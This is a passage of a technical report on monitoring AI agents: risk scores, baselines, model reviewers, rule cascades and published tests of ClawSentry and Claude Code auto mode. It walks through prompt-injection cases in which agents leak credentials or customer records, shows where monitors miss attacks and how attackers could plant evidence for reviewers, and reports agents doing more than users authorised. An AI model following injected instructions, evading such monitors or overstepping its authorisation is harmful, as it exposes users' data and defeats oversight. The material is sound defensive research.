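| D6 | Signs of injected instructions | 0 to 3 | A document with hidden commands |

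The ranges come from documentation that Wang and colleagues published with an earlier release of the software. Their paper doesn't state any. It gives this formula, with the settings from its high-security benchmark:

B = 0.40 × max(D1, D2, D3) + 0.25 × D4 + 0.15 × D5

S = B × (1 + 0.70 × D6/3)

B is the base score and S is the final score. An event is low risk if S is below 0.50, medium risk from 0.50, high risk from 1.20 and critical from 1.80. With every input at its highest value, S is 3.40.

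The formula takes the maximum of D1, D2 and D3 because these inputs often describe the same thing. For example, a command that deletes a system folder uses a dangerous tool on a sensitive target and contains a dangerous pattern. If all three inputs are 3, the maximum contributes 1.20 to B. Adding them would contribute 3.60, which would count one deletion as three separate pieces of evidence.

The maximum also discards information. A tool rated 2 acting on a target rated 2 gets the same score as that tool acting on a harmless target. ClawSentry relies on its fixed rules for the worst combinations.

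Another product, grith, adds up its filters' scores. According to grith's *Composite scoring*, the system allows a request that scores 3.0 or less, queues one that scores up to 8.0 and denies anything higher. Three of the filters subtract a point when they recognise something as safe. An ordinary request to the code-hosting site GitHub scores 0.5 for the operation and loses two points for the familiar destination, which gives −1.5. A sum like this is easy to explain, but each new filter can raise the scores of events the others already covered, so the thresholds need reviewing whenever somebody adds one. The reduction for a familiar destination also applies when the data shouldn't be going there.

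In ClawSentry, signs of injection multiply the base score instead of adding to it. If an agent opens a poisoned web page with a harmless tool and nothing else is suspicious, B and S are both zero, however obvious the hidden instruction is. The injection raises the score only once the agent does something risky. At A5 in case A, the credentials file alone gives D2 = 3 and a score of 1.20, which is already high, and D6 = 3 raises the score to 2.04, which is critical. But the hidden text was in the setup guide at A4, so D6 can be above zero at A5 only if the system carries the finding forward.

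Wang and colleagues use the score to route events, not as a verdict on them. ClawSentry sends uncertain events to its model reviewers.

### Scoring case B

The inputs here are assumptions. The comment tool gets D1 = 1 because it can write text but do little else, and a customer record gets D2 = 1. No shell command is involved, so D3 = 0, and the company trusts its own agent, so D5 = 0. Where D6 = 2, the system has detected the hidden instruction in the ticket and carried that finding forward to the comment.

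| Event | Maximum of D1 to D3 | D4 | D6 | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record read in an ordinary session | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | Low |
| The comment after a fast burst of reads | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.32 | High |
| The same comment without injection evidence | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 | Medium |
| The comment after reads spread over a long time | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.59 | Medium |
| The comment at the pace given in case B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.95 | Medium |

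For the fast burst, B is 0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.90. The injection evidence multiplies it by 1 + 0.70 × 2/3, or about 1.47, which gives 1.32.

The last row applies to case B as described. ClawSentry's default rate limits set D4 to 2 only for ten calls to one tool within five seconds. The support agent reads one record about every two seconds, which meets the milder limit of 20 calls within a minute and sets D4 to 1. The leak is therefore rated medium risk, and whether the company stops it depends on how the system handles medium events.

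Part of the reason is that D4 takes the larger of two signals, the number of recent high-risk events and unusually fast activity. Reading a customer record scores 0.40, too low to count as high-risk, so 40 such reads don't raise D4 unless they come quickly. Risk-based alerting would add them up at any speed. Suppose a rule gives 2 points each time the agent reads a record unrelated to its ticket. Case B has 39 such reads, so the total is 78 before the agent writes its comment. The rule needs the ticket's customer number, because if it gave 2 points for every record, an agent that properly answered 39 tickets would reach the same total.

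A missing setting can also distort the score. Wang and colleagues list a missing trust level as an example of high risk under D5. If an operator never sets a trust level and D5 is therefore 2, every event's score rises by 0.30. Reading a single record then scores 0.70, so the system treats routine work as medium risk.

### Departure from usual behaviour

ClawSentry's weights are numbers that somebody chose. A behavioural baseline, which is a record of what the agent normally does, lets a system score events without anyone deciding how dangerous each one is. A common measure is

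z = (x − μ)/σ,

where x is the new value, μ is the average of past values and σ is their standard deviation, or typical spread. If the support agent normally reads 2 records per ticket with a standard deviation of 1, reading 40 gives z = 38. Such counts are usually lopsided, because most tickets need one record and a few need many. It is often clearer to report what share of past tickets needed at least as many.

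A simpler baseline lists what an agent has done before and flags anything new. Texas Instruments added rules for "newly seen" activity, and such a rule would flag the unfamiliar host at A7. It would also flag a coding agent that downloads a package from a new site at the developer's request.

A risk score can flag legitimate work because it is unusual. Gosmar and Dahl (2026) tested a monitor for conversations between agents in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*. Its behavioural check found patterns across several messages that fixed rules had missed, but it couldn't distinguish legitimate repetition from an agent probing for information. A support agent that contacts 40 customers about a product recall would look much like the agent in case B.

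Canale and Soulis found a related problem when they tried to separate AI agents from other software. They paired agents with harmless "twins", the same programs connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two detection rules based only on processes and connections flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also identified the remote service, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs. The test used 12 artificial agents on one workstation, and none was compromised, so it provides little evidence about error rates for compromised agents. However, it shows that two programs with different purposes can have identical patterns of activity. A detector monitoring a support agent would similarly need information about what the ticket asked for.

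An agent's usual behaviour also changes with its task and model version. A coding agent that repaired tests last week may be moving a database this week, and a new model may read twice as many files for the same job. An operator can therefore keep a separate baseline for each type of task and each model version. The operator should take the type of task from the ticket system or the user's request, because a compromised agent could misdescribe its work. Before a model update goes live, the operator can run the new version on past tasks to collect a fresh baseline, and rely more on rules until there is enough data.

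A baseline that learns from every session can also gradually come to include an attack as normal behavior. Leaving suspicious sessions out until someone has reviewed them reduces this risk, but the baseline then adapts more slowly.

### A model reviewer's rating

A language model can also produce the risk score. It can read both the ticket and the comment and rate how well they fit together, which a count of records or a table of weights can't do.

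Gosmar and Dahl compared this with other methods on 1,000 artificial messages, half of them attacks such as prompt injection, data exfiltration and misuse of tools. They reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged messages that are attacks with the share of attacks caught. Fixed rules alone reached 0.38. A reviewer using the model Gemma 4 12B reached 0.86 with a false positive rate of 11%, which means it caught about 84% of the attacks. Each review took several seconds on a laptop, while the rules and the behavioural check took well under a millisecond.

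When any one component could flag a message, the combined monitor did no better than the reviewer alone. Such a monitor catches everything its components catch, but it also raises all their false alarms. When only the most precise rules could act without the reviewer, the monitor matched the reviewer's score. This supports using the methods that need little computation to settle clear cases, and it is evidence against letting every available sign flag a message on its own.

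The test is a limited guide to protecting an agent with tools. Another language model wrote the messages from guidelines, so real attacks may look different. Messages between agents also contain less context than a full record of tool calls. A reviewer's ratings depend on the model behind it. The second model in the test, Qwen3 8B, was more cautious about flagging messages than Gemma, so a threshold that suits Gemma may not suit Qwen. An operator who changes the model has to check the thresholds again.

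### Double counting and arbitrary weights

A maximum within one event doesn't prevent double counting across several records. The upload at A7 leaves entries in the agent's log, the process records and the network records. If each source has a search worth 25 points, a system that adds them scores the upload at 75. The same upload could also meet Splunk's condition of three data sources within three days. The condition based on tactics is more reliable because obtaining credentials at A5 and moving data out at A7 are separate steps of an attack, whichever logs record them.

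The remedy is to merge all records of one action before scoring it. The system can then take the largest score within each action and add the scores of different actions. This depends on shared identifiers that link a tool call to its process and network traffic, so poor linking inflates the scores.

Weights are harder to defend because different settings can give the same event a different risk level. The documentation for the earlier release of ClawSentry lists these defaults: 0.60 for the maximum, 0.25 for D4, 0.15 for D5 and 0.50 for the injection multiplier, with thresholds of 0.80, 1.50 and 2.20. With the same inputs, the comment after a fast burst scores 1.47 (medium) under these defaults and 1.32 (high) under the paper's settings.

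Wang and colleagues measured what happened when they removed ClawSentry's review of new skills and its memory of denied actions, but they don't report removing the score or varying its weights. Their overall results therefore can't show how much the formula contributes.

An operator can at least find out which decisions depend on a weight by changing that weight alone, recalculating the scores of past events and listing the events that move to another level. If the weight of D4 in the paper's settings falls from 0.25 to 0.20, the score of the comment after a fast burst drops from 1.32 to 1.17 and its level becomes medium. An event this sensitive to a small change is a good candidate for a rule. In case B, a data-flow rule on the comment would determine the response whatever the score.

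With enough past events labelled harmful or harmless, a statistical method such as logistic regression can instead find the weights that best separate the two. The quality of these weights depends on the labelled events, and few companies have recorded many attacks on their own agents.

### Slow activity and the expiry of evidence

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a high-risk event stops counting towards D4 after five minutes, and the rate limits use windows of at most one minute. Short windows keep a mistake in the morning from affecting work in the afternoon, but they can miss slow activity. If the agent in case B read one record every ten minutes, no five-minute window would contain more than one read.

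Evidence can fade gradually instead of disappearing at a fixed moment. Each time a new sign arrives, the system updates the total:

R′ = R × 2^(−t/h) + s

R is the old total, R′ is the new total, s is the score of the new sign, and t is the time since the last update. The half-life, h, is the time in which old evidence loses half its value. With a half-life of one day, a sign worth 20 points counts for 10 a day later and 5 the day after that. If the 39 unrelated reads in case B scored 2 points each and came ten minutes apart, they would still add up to about 71 points, compared with 78 without decay.

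A score that counts events over a long period also collects harmless signs, especially from an agent that works day and night. A support agent that answers 500 tickets a day will gather more of them than one that answers 20. Dividing by the amount of work helps, for example by tracking unrelated records per ticket. Many operators will want one total over a few minutes that can hold a call and another over several days that alerts an analyst. Apger and Mills recommend long look-back periods for slow attacks. They warn that a team can't always depend on the score, so they also alert on activity across several tactics.

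### What calibration requires

None of these scores is a probability. A ClawSentry score of 1.32 doesn't mean harm is twice as likely as at 0.66, and a model reviewer that returns "90%" may be wrong far more often than one time in ten. A score is calibrated when its stated probability matches how often harm occurs, so that about 20% of events rated 20% turn out to be harmful.

To calibrate a score, an operator needs past events that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. The harmless events should come from the agent's real work, but most of the harmful ones must come from staged attacks because real attacks are rare. The operator groups the events by score, calculates the share of harmful events in each group, then checks those shares on a separate set of events not used in the calculation. All variants of one attack should go into the same set, either for calculation or for checking,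 because otherwise the check only shows that the system recognises near copies.

Each group also has to contain enough events to give a reliable estimate. If 2 of 20 events in a group are harmful, the observed share is 10%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

Test sets usually contain far more attacks than real work does, so the result needs a correction. In terms of odds, meaning harmful events divided by harmless ones, the correction is

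odds in use = odds in the test group × (overall odds in use ÷ overall odds in the test).

Suppose half the events in a test are attacks, and one group contains 90 harmful events and 10 harmless ones. The odds that an event in that group is harmful are 9 to 1. If only one event in 1,000 is harmful in real work, the odds become 9 × 1/999, and the chance that such an event is harmful is about 0.9% instead of 90%. This calculation assumes that attacks and ordinary events each get the same spread of scores in real work as in the test, which may not hold if attackers adapt to the system.

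Gosmar and Dahl adjusted only the thresholds for Qwen3 8B, using one part of their messages, and its F1 on the remaining part rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Such a large gain from a simple change suggests that a reviewer that looks weak may only have a badly placed threshold. However, both parts came from the same artificial collection, so an operator would have to repeat the adjustment on events from their own agents, and again whenever the model, the type of task or a weight changes.

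Where labelled attacks are too scarce for any of this, the score can still rank events so that analysts look at the highest first. The right cutoff then depends on how much harm a missed attack and a false alarm would each do.

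## Deciding on events that no rule covers

After scoring an event, the system still has to act on it. It also has to act on events that no rule covers, and what it does with them is called the default action. The system can allow such an event, block it or send it for review.

### Allow, block or review

Allowing events that no rule covers does no harm until someone tries an attack that nobody wrote a rule for, which the system then lets through. This default suits actions that change nothing or are easy to reverse, such as reading a file in the project folder. It is a poor default for shell commands. The coding agent OpenCode lets its operator assign "allow", "ask" or "deny" to patterns of shell commands and set a default for commands that match none of them. Apache Magpie, an open-source project, includes a tool that audits these settings and flags any that use "allow" as the default.

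Blocking every event that no rule covers stops unforeseen attacks, but also legitimate work that nobody foresaw. Someone has to extend the permitted list whenever the agent's work changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar maintenance for sandboxes, which confine an agent to an isolated environment: each new capability has to be configured, and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. Blocking works better for an agent with a narrow, stable job. If the support agent in case B has only ever needed five tools, a call to a sixth is suspicious.

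Review lets the system judge each event separately, but it takes time and depends on the reviewer's judgment. According to Anthropic, users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so a person who reviews everything mostly confirms harmless requests. A model reviewer doesn't get tired, but it is slow and makes mistakes. Review also needs a default for when the reviewer doesn't answer. In ClawSentry, an action that requires review stays held if the reviewer fails.

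A rough calculation helps with the choice. Let p be the chance that an event is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful event through, F the cost of stopping a harmless one, and r the cost of a review. If the reviewer has a miss rate m and a false positive rate f, the average cost per event is:

- allow: pH
- block: (1 − p)F
- review: r + pmH + (1 − p)fF

Suppose that one event in 1,000 is harmful, and that allowing a harmful event takes up 10,000 minutes of staff time, wrongly blocking a harmless one takes up 5 minutes and reviewing any event takes up 0.1. Allowing everything then takes up an average of 10 minutes per event, and blocking everything takes up about 5. A reviewer that misses 17% of harmful events and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones lowers the average to 1.8 minutes. With a reviewer that misses 81% and wrongly blocks 19.8%, the average is 9.2 minutes, which is worse than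 blocking everything. The times are invented, but both pairs of error rates come from published tests of Claude Code's auto mode.

An operator can set a different default for each type of event:

| Event that no rule covers | Reasonable default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The coding agent reads a file in the project folder | Allow | It happens constantly and changes nothing |
| The coding agent uploads to a new host, as at A7 | Review | Some uploads are legitimate, but nobody can recall the data |
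| The support agent calls a tool it has never needed | Block | Its job is stable, so few such calls are legitimate |
| The support agent writes a comment for an outsider, as at B4 | Review | Comments are routine, and the harm depends on what they contain |

### Combining rules with a reviewer

A system with rules and a reviewer needs a way to combine their findings into one decision. If either can flag an event, the system produces the false alarms of both. If both must agree, there are fewer false alarms, but an attack gets through when either misses it. A majority vote needs at least three methods. In a cascade, the most precise rules decide first and the reviewer handles the remaining events.

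Gosmar and Dahl compared all four on their 1,000 artificial messages. The 500 attacks consisted of 200 prompt injections, 100 attempts to extract data, 100 false claims or attempts to elicit them, 50 misuses of tools and 50 identity attacks. Many of the 500 harmless messages contained suspicious phrases, for example because they quoted an attack or discussed a security flaw.

The rules were four text patterns. A behavioural check looked for bursts of messages and repeated probing, and a model reviewer rated each message for five types of risk. The table gives the results with Gemma 4 12B as the reviewer. Recall is the share of attacks that the system flagged, or 100% minus the miss rate.

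| Method or combination | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 72.2% | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| Behavioural check alone | 100% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Rules or behavioural check | 76.0% | 31.6% | 10.0% |
| Reviewer alone | 88.0% | 83.8% | 11.4% |
| Rules or reviewer | 83.3% | 83.8% | 16.8% |
| Behavioural check or reviewer | 88.0% | 83.8% | 11.4% |
| Any of the three | 83.3% | 83.8% | 16.8% |
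| Both rules and reviewer | 85.0% | 26.0% | 4.6% |
| Majority of the three | 87.3% | 31.6% | 4.6% |
| Cascade | 88.0% | 83.8% | 11.4% |

The rules found 130 of the 180 easy attacks and none of the 320 medium or hard ones. Gemma found all 180 easy attacks, 146 of the 185 medium ones and 93 of the 135 hard ones. Because Gemma caught every attack that the rules caught, letting the rules flag messages alongside it caught no further attacks and added 27 false alarms. The rules missed 74% of all attacks and Gemma missed 16.2%. If those misses had been independent, the two methods together would have missed about 12% (0.74 × 0.162) instead of 16.2%.

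Requiring the rules and Gemma to agree lowered the false positive rate to 4.6%, but missed 289 of the 419 attacks Gemma had found. A majority vote missed 261. Both approaches could discard a strong method's correct detection because a weak method had missed the attack.

The rules were more useful alongside a more cautious reviewer. With Qwen3 8B at its original thresholds, the results were:

| Method or combination | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
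|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 95.2% | 43.4% | 2.2% |
| Any of the three | 82.6% | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Both rules and reviewer | 97.1% | 19.8% | 0.6% |
| Majority of the three | 97.1% | 19.8% | 0.6% |
| Cascade | 91.0% | 46.4% | 4.6% |

The rules and the behavioural check caught 59 attacks that Qwen had missed, but they also raised 47 more false alarms. In a separate test on 100 longer conversations, half of them attacks, the rules caught 23 attacks and the behavioural check caught 40. Together they caught all 50, because each caught attacks that the other missed. However, the behavioural check also flagged 25 of the 50 harmless conversations. Letting any single method raise a flag is therefore worthwhile when the methods miss different attacks and none raises many false alarms.

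For the cascade, Gosmar and Dahl chose two of the four patterns based on their wording, before counting any results. One detected requests for sensitive files, and the other detected attempts to switch off safety restrictions. These two rules settled 89 of the 1,000 messages on their own, and the final decisions matched Gemma's. This avoided about 9% of the reviews, which took an average of 9.5 seconds each.

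The two rules were less precise than this suggests. With Qwen, the cascade raised 12 false alarms that Qwen alone did not, so at least 12 of the 89 messages were harmless. Gemma alone had flagged the same 12. An operator should measure a rule's precision separately before letting it block anything without human review.

The researchers graded difficulty largely by whether an attack contained the phrases the rules match, and they wrote the tool misuse messages so that the rules wouldn't match them. The rules were therefore bound to do badly on the harder attacks, and might do better on real attacks. Gemma was much better at detecting attacks than at categorizing them. It put only 8 of the 50 identity attacks in the right category, so a system shouldn't choose its response from the category alone.

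### ClawSentry's three tiers

The cascade saved few reviews because its rules could only flag messages, so every message they didn't flag went to the reviewer. ClawSentry's rules can also clear events, such as reading an ordinary workspace file. Wang and colleagues arrange the system in three tiers:

| Tier | How it judges an event | Which events it handles |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Fixed rules and the risk score, without a language model | All events |
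| L2 | Text patterns and a single reading by a model reviewer | Events whose purpose is unclear |
| L3 | A model reviewer that can search files and the session's history over several steps | Events that L2 can't settle, or that a rule sends there directly |

In case B, the comment at B4 gets a medium score and breaks none of ClawSentry's fixed rules. If the operator sends medium-risk events to L2, the reviewer can compare the comment with the ticket, a check that isn't part of any L1 score.

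The L2 reviewer may raise the risk that L1 assigned whenever it finds a reason. It may lower the risk only if it has a clearance that the system validates separately and that is limited to the event under review and its effect. For example, a clearance to read one file can't be used to release an upload. If a fixed rule has made a hard finding, such as that a high-danger tool is acting on a credential, the reviewer can't override it.

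The reviewer can raise the risk but can't overrule a fixed rule, because it may read text written by the attacker. Suppose that a fixed rule has stopped the upload at A7, and the hidden instruction in the setup guide claims that company policy requires the upload. A reviewer that searches the session's history might find this claim and believe it. If the reviewer could overrule the rule, the attacker would only have to persuade the reviewer. An attacker who tricks the reviewer into raising the risk only delays the agent's work.

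For the same reason, the L3 reviewer's tools let it read, but not run commands, write files or use the network. If hostile text misleads it, it may give a bad assessment, but it can't carry out the attack itself. Because hard findings are final, no reviewer can correct a mistaken one, so an operator should reserve them for conditions that are almost never legitimate.

### ClawSentry's review volume and attack results

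Wang and colleagues counted the reviews in 300 runs, which tested five reviewer models on the same 60 attack cases. L1 processed 8,310 events. Of these, 1,036 went to L2 and 114 to L3, so the number of model reviews was 13.8% of the number of events. This share ranged from 12.2% to 15.5% across the five reviewers. These figures don't show the saving in time or money, because an L3 review can involve many steps. Every case included an attack, so the share may differ in ordinary work.

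On a benchmark of 155 cases, Wang and colleagues compared attack success with and without ClawSentry for five combinations of agent and model:

| Agent and model | Unprotected | With ClawSentry |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 12.50% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 15.03% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 12.40% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-2.7 | 34.2% | 9.09% |
| Kimi CLI, Kimi-K2.5 | 49.7% | 10.20% |

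Attack success fell from 33.5–49.7% without protection to 9.09–15.03% with it. The researchers ran only the protected agents and took the unprotected figures from the benchmark's publication. They ran both conditions in a smaller comparison with pattern hooks and found a similar drop, so the borrowed figures alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

The three tiers account for only part of the reduction. ClawSentry also reviews each new skill before the agent first uses it and keeps a record of the actions it has denied. On a sample of 60 cases, attack success was 12.73% with the full system, 23.73% without the skill review and 19.30% without the record of denials. The tests ran with nobody present, so the system blocked every action it would have deferred to a person. More attacks might succeed if a company's staff approved some of those actions.

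Wang and colleagues point out that the benchmark's designers wrote their attacks without knowing ClawSentry's rules or patterns. An attacker who knows them could search for an action that L1 clears, or plant evidence for the reviewers to find. The results are good evidence that ClawSentry protects against malicious skills written for general use, but a determined attacker might succeed more often.

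### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a model reviewer, decides on a tool call in this order:

1. It applies explicit rules. A "deny" rule blocks the call, and an "allow" rule lets it through.
2. It exempts actions that it treats as low-risk. These include built-in tools that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project folder.
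3. It sends everything else to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

When a user switches to auto mode, it drops "allow" rules that could let any code run, such as one that permits every Python script, because otherwise the reviewer would never receive the most dangerous commands. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project from review because developers can inspect and undo them through version control.

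The reviewer works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the same material again and reasons through it before making a final decision. The first stage catches more of the dangerous actions, and the second removes most of its false alarms. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands over to the user. If no user is available, it ends the process.

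The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow a harmful action, or tool results, which might contain hidden instructions. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on the company's test of overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help does more than the user authorised. When it received only tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. A separate check scans tool results and adds a warning for the agent if they look like an injection.

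In case A, the reviewer wouldn't receive the hidden instruction in the setup guide. It would still have the request to fix a test and the command that uploads an archive, which is enough to question the upload. A reviewer built this way would have more difficulty with case B, because the agent reads the ticket through a tool and the reviewer couldn't check which customer wrote it. It could still find 40 customers' records in the comment, but a comment with only one other customer's record might look like a normal reply.

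### Why two tests of auto mode disagree

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026. A month later, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) reported much higher rates from an independent test.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 tool calls by its employees | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 52 real overeager actions | 17% | Not measured |
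| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts at exfiltration | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues: all 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues: the 160 actions that reached the reviewer | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up proposed code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

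To test for this type of mistake, Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they could cover and how risky the setting was. The test placed similar items that the user had no authority over alongside the right ones. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covered one job, but other people had jobs with nearly identical names.

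The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model judged 142 of them unsafe and 111 safe, and a person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44. Auto mode let through 115 of the unsafe actions and blocked 22 of the safe ones.

Some of the misses happened because auto mode never sent the action to its reviewer. The agent made 93 of its changes by editing files in the project folder, which auto mode exempts from review, and 51 of those edits were unsafe. For example, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing a stored file, it edited the list of files instead. Even if the reviewer had judged every other action correctly, auto mode would have had a miss rate of 51/142, or 36%. Such edits were unusually attractive in this test because the lists were inside the project folder and some commands were hard to find.

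Even among the 160 actions that reached the reviewer, it missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%), so most of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from the tasks rather than the exemption. A request to cancel a job looks legitimate unless the reviewer knows who owns the job, and auto mode withholds the tool results that would contain this information. The false positive rate among the reviewed actions was higher than the overall 19.8% because the overall figure includes 42 safe exempt edits that auto mode could not have blocked.

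Ji and colleagues stress that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's, and there is no reason to expect auto mode to miss 81% of dangerous actions in ordinary use. But the test shows that a system can have a low error rate on everyday work and a very high one on ambiguous requests. The test also included no attackers, so it can't be used to estimate how often auto mode would stop a hijacked agent.

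### Newer tests

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that auto mode had become the default for most paid plans and reported that it had done at least as well as manual approval in the company's tests. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode by default from version 2.1.283.

Tests of prompt injection have given conflicting results. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes an outside evaluation with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, but Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Crosley (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that a security researcher later succeeded in three or four of five runs with each of three versions of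 an attack. These runs are too few to estimate a general success rate, but they show that some attacks succeed. Both results depend on the agent's own resistance to injection, so neither measures the reviewer alone.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested several approval systems on 682 programming tasks in which an agent could cause harm through an injected instruction, a mistake or a dangerous request. Harm still occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 15.0% with CARE, a cascade of rules and a model reviewer, compared with 19.7% without any approval system. Auto mode used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its reviewer instead of Anthropic's model, so the result applies to the design, not the product as sold. The comparison between auto mode and no approval system is only approximate because auto mode ran inside Claude Code and the run without approval used another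 framework.

Wu and colleagues then tested the systems on 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a program that the user had asked the agent to run. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, and CARE in 69.6%. The systems had little chance of telling the two versions apart, because the text they judged was the same in both. For example, a command to delete old build files may also delete the source code if someone has altered the project's build script. Adding a model reviewer to a set of rules doesn't help much with such attacks if both judge only the text of the command.

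The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and sends the reviewer a short report of the effects. If the reviewer rejects them, Caper restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 6.7% on the 682 tasks and to 7.8% on the hidden attacks, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. Without the report, the same reviewer blocked 61.8% of the twins, even when it had to predict the effects from the command and the files involved.

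In case A, such a trial run would show that the command at A7 tries to contact an outside host. Caper's copy has no network access, so nothing would leave the machine. The method is less useful in case B, because a comment in an outside system isn't a change to a local workspace. A program could also behave well during the trial and do harm later, and Wu and colleagues did not test against attackers who try this.

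### When a reviewed event should become a rule

A model reviewer that blocks the comment at B4 today could allow a similar one next week. A rule would decide such comments immediately and consistently. Turning a verdict into a rule makes sense when the recorded facts are enough to decide every similar event.

For B4, the operator could proceed as follows:

1. Have a person confirm that the reviewer was right.
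2. Describe the harmful effect, which is that an outsider can read a comment containing several customers' records. A rule that looks for the wording of this comment would catch only copies of it.
3. Run the rule on past sessions and read every event it would have stopped.
4. Let the rule record matches for a while without blocking anything.
5. Start enforcing it, with a named owner and a date for checking whether it's still needed.

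The third step might uncover the reply about a parcel left with a neighbour who is also a customer. The operator can then add an exception, or have the rule hold the comment for review instead of blocking it.

ClawSentry's fixed rule against repeating a denied action is a temporary version of this. If the agent tries another tool that might have the same effect, the event goes to L3. Wang and colleagues limit the record of denied actions to one session, so a mistaken denial doesn't affect later sessions.

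A verdict that depended on the user's request should not become a rule. For example, blocking A5 is right for this test but not for one that needs a database password. A verdict on a command that runs other code is also a poor basis for a rule, because the same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, as with the build command that Wu and colleagues describe.

Permissions need more evidence than blocks. Anthropic found that its reviewer sometimes treated an earlier approval as consent for a similar action, and warns that "one approval isn't a pattern". If n similar events were all harmless, the share of harmful ones could still be as high as

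1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. For 20 events this is about 14%, and for 300 it is about 1%. Even this assumes that later events resemble the earlier ones, and an attacker could deliberately send harmless requests until the operator writes an "allow" rule.

A wrong "allow" rule is harder to notice than a wrong "block" rule, because the reviewer no longer receives the events the rule covers. An operator can keep sending the reviewer a small random sample of the allowed events, and withdraw the rule if any of them is harmful.

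## Setting thresholds and counting false alarms

A detector's threshold determines how many attacks it catches and how many harmless actions it flags. Because attacks are rare, even a detector that seldom makes mistakes raises mostly false alarms. These take up reviewers' time or block work.

### Why a small error rate produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. A detector flags 83% of the harmful actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones, the rates in Anthropic's own tests of auto mode.

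| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8.3 | 400 | 408 |
| Not flagged | 1.7 | 99,590 | 99,592 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

About 2% of the flagged actions are harmful. If a person spends five minutes on each flagged action, reviewing them all takes 34 hours a day, more than four people can do working full time.

In general,

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of actions that are harmful, d is the share of harmful actions that the detector flags, and f is the false positive rate. Catching every attack would raise precision in the example only from 2.0% to 2.4%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 4%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless action in 12,000. Ten harmful actions a day is also a lot for most companies. With one a day, precision drops to 0.2% and the workload hardly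 changes.

This argument goes back to *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), which concluded that the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's performance. The base-rate fallacy means interpreting a test result without considering how rare the condition is. The journal version (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is 99% accurate. A person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

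Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied alerts at a US supercomputing centre with a security team of nine. Its network monitor raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day from 2018 to 2022, and about 0.01% of them were associated with successful attacks. At least 27% came from attacks that failed. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. An agent could cause a similar alert by reading a credentials file to get the password for a database test. Fixing errors in the rule wouldn't remove such alerts, because the rule already works as intended.

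A large number of alerts didn't guarantee good coverage either. The network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in that period. The centre's network is unusually open to outside researchers, so a typical company's figures would differ.

### Grouping alerts by session

Reviewers can read all the alerts from one session together. How much time this saves depends on how the false alarms are distributed.

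Suppose the 100,000 actions come from 2,000 sessions of 50 actions each. If false alarms occur at random, the chance that a harmless session contains at least one is

1 − 0.996^50 ≈ 18%.

Reviewers would then have to read about 363 harmless sessions instead of 400 false alarms, which is little improvement. A false positive rate is hard to interpret without its unit, since 0.4% per action is 18% per session here.

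False alarms often cluster because the same build script sets off the same rule repeatedly. If each affected session contained ten of them, the 400 false alarms would come from 40 sessions. If the ten harmful actions came from two compromised sessions, reviewers would have 42 sessions to read. Even at 15 minutes per session, that would take 10.5 hours instead of 34.

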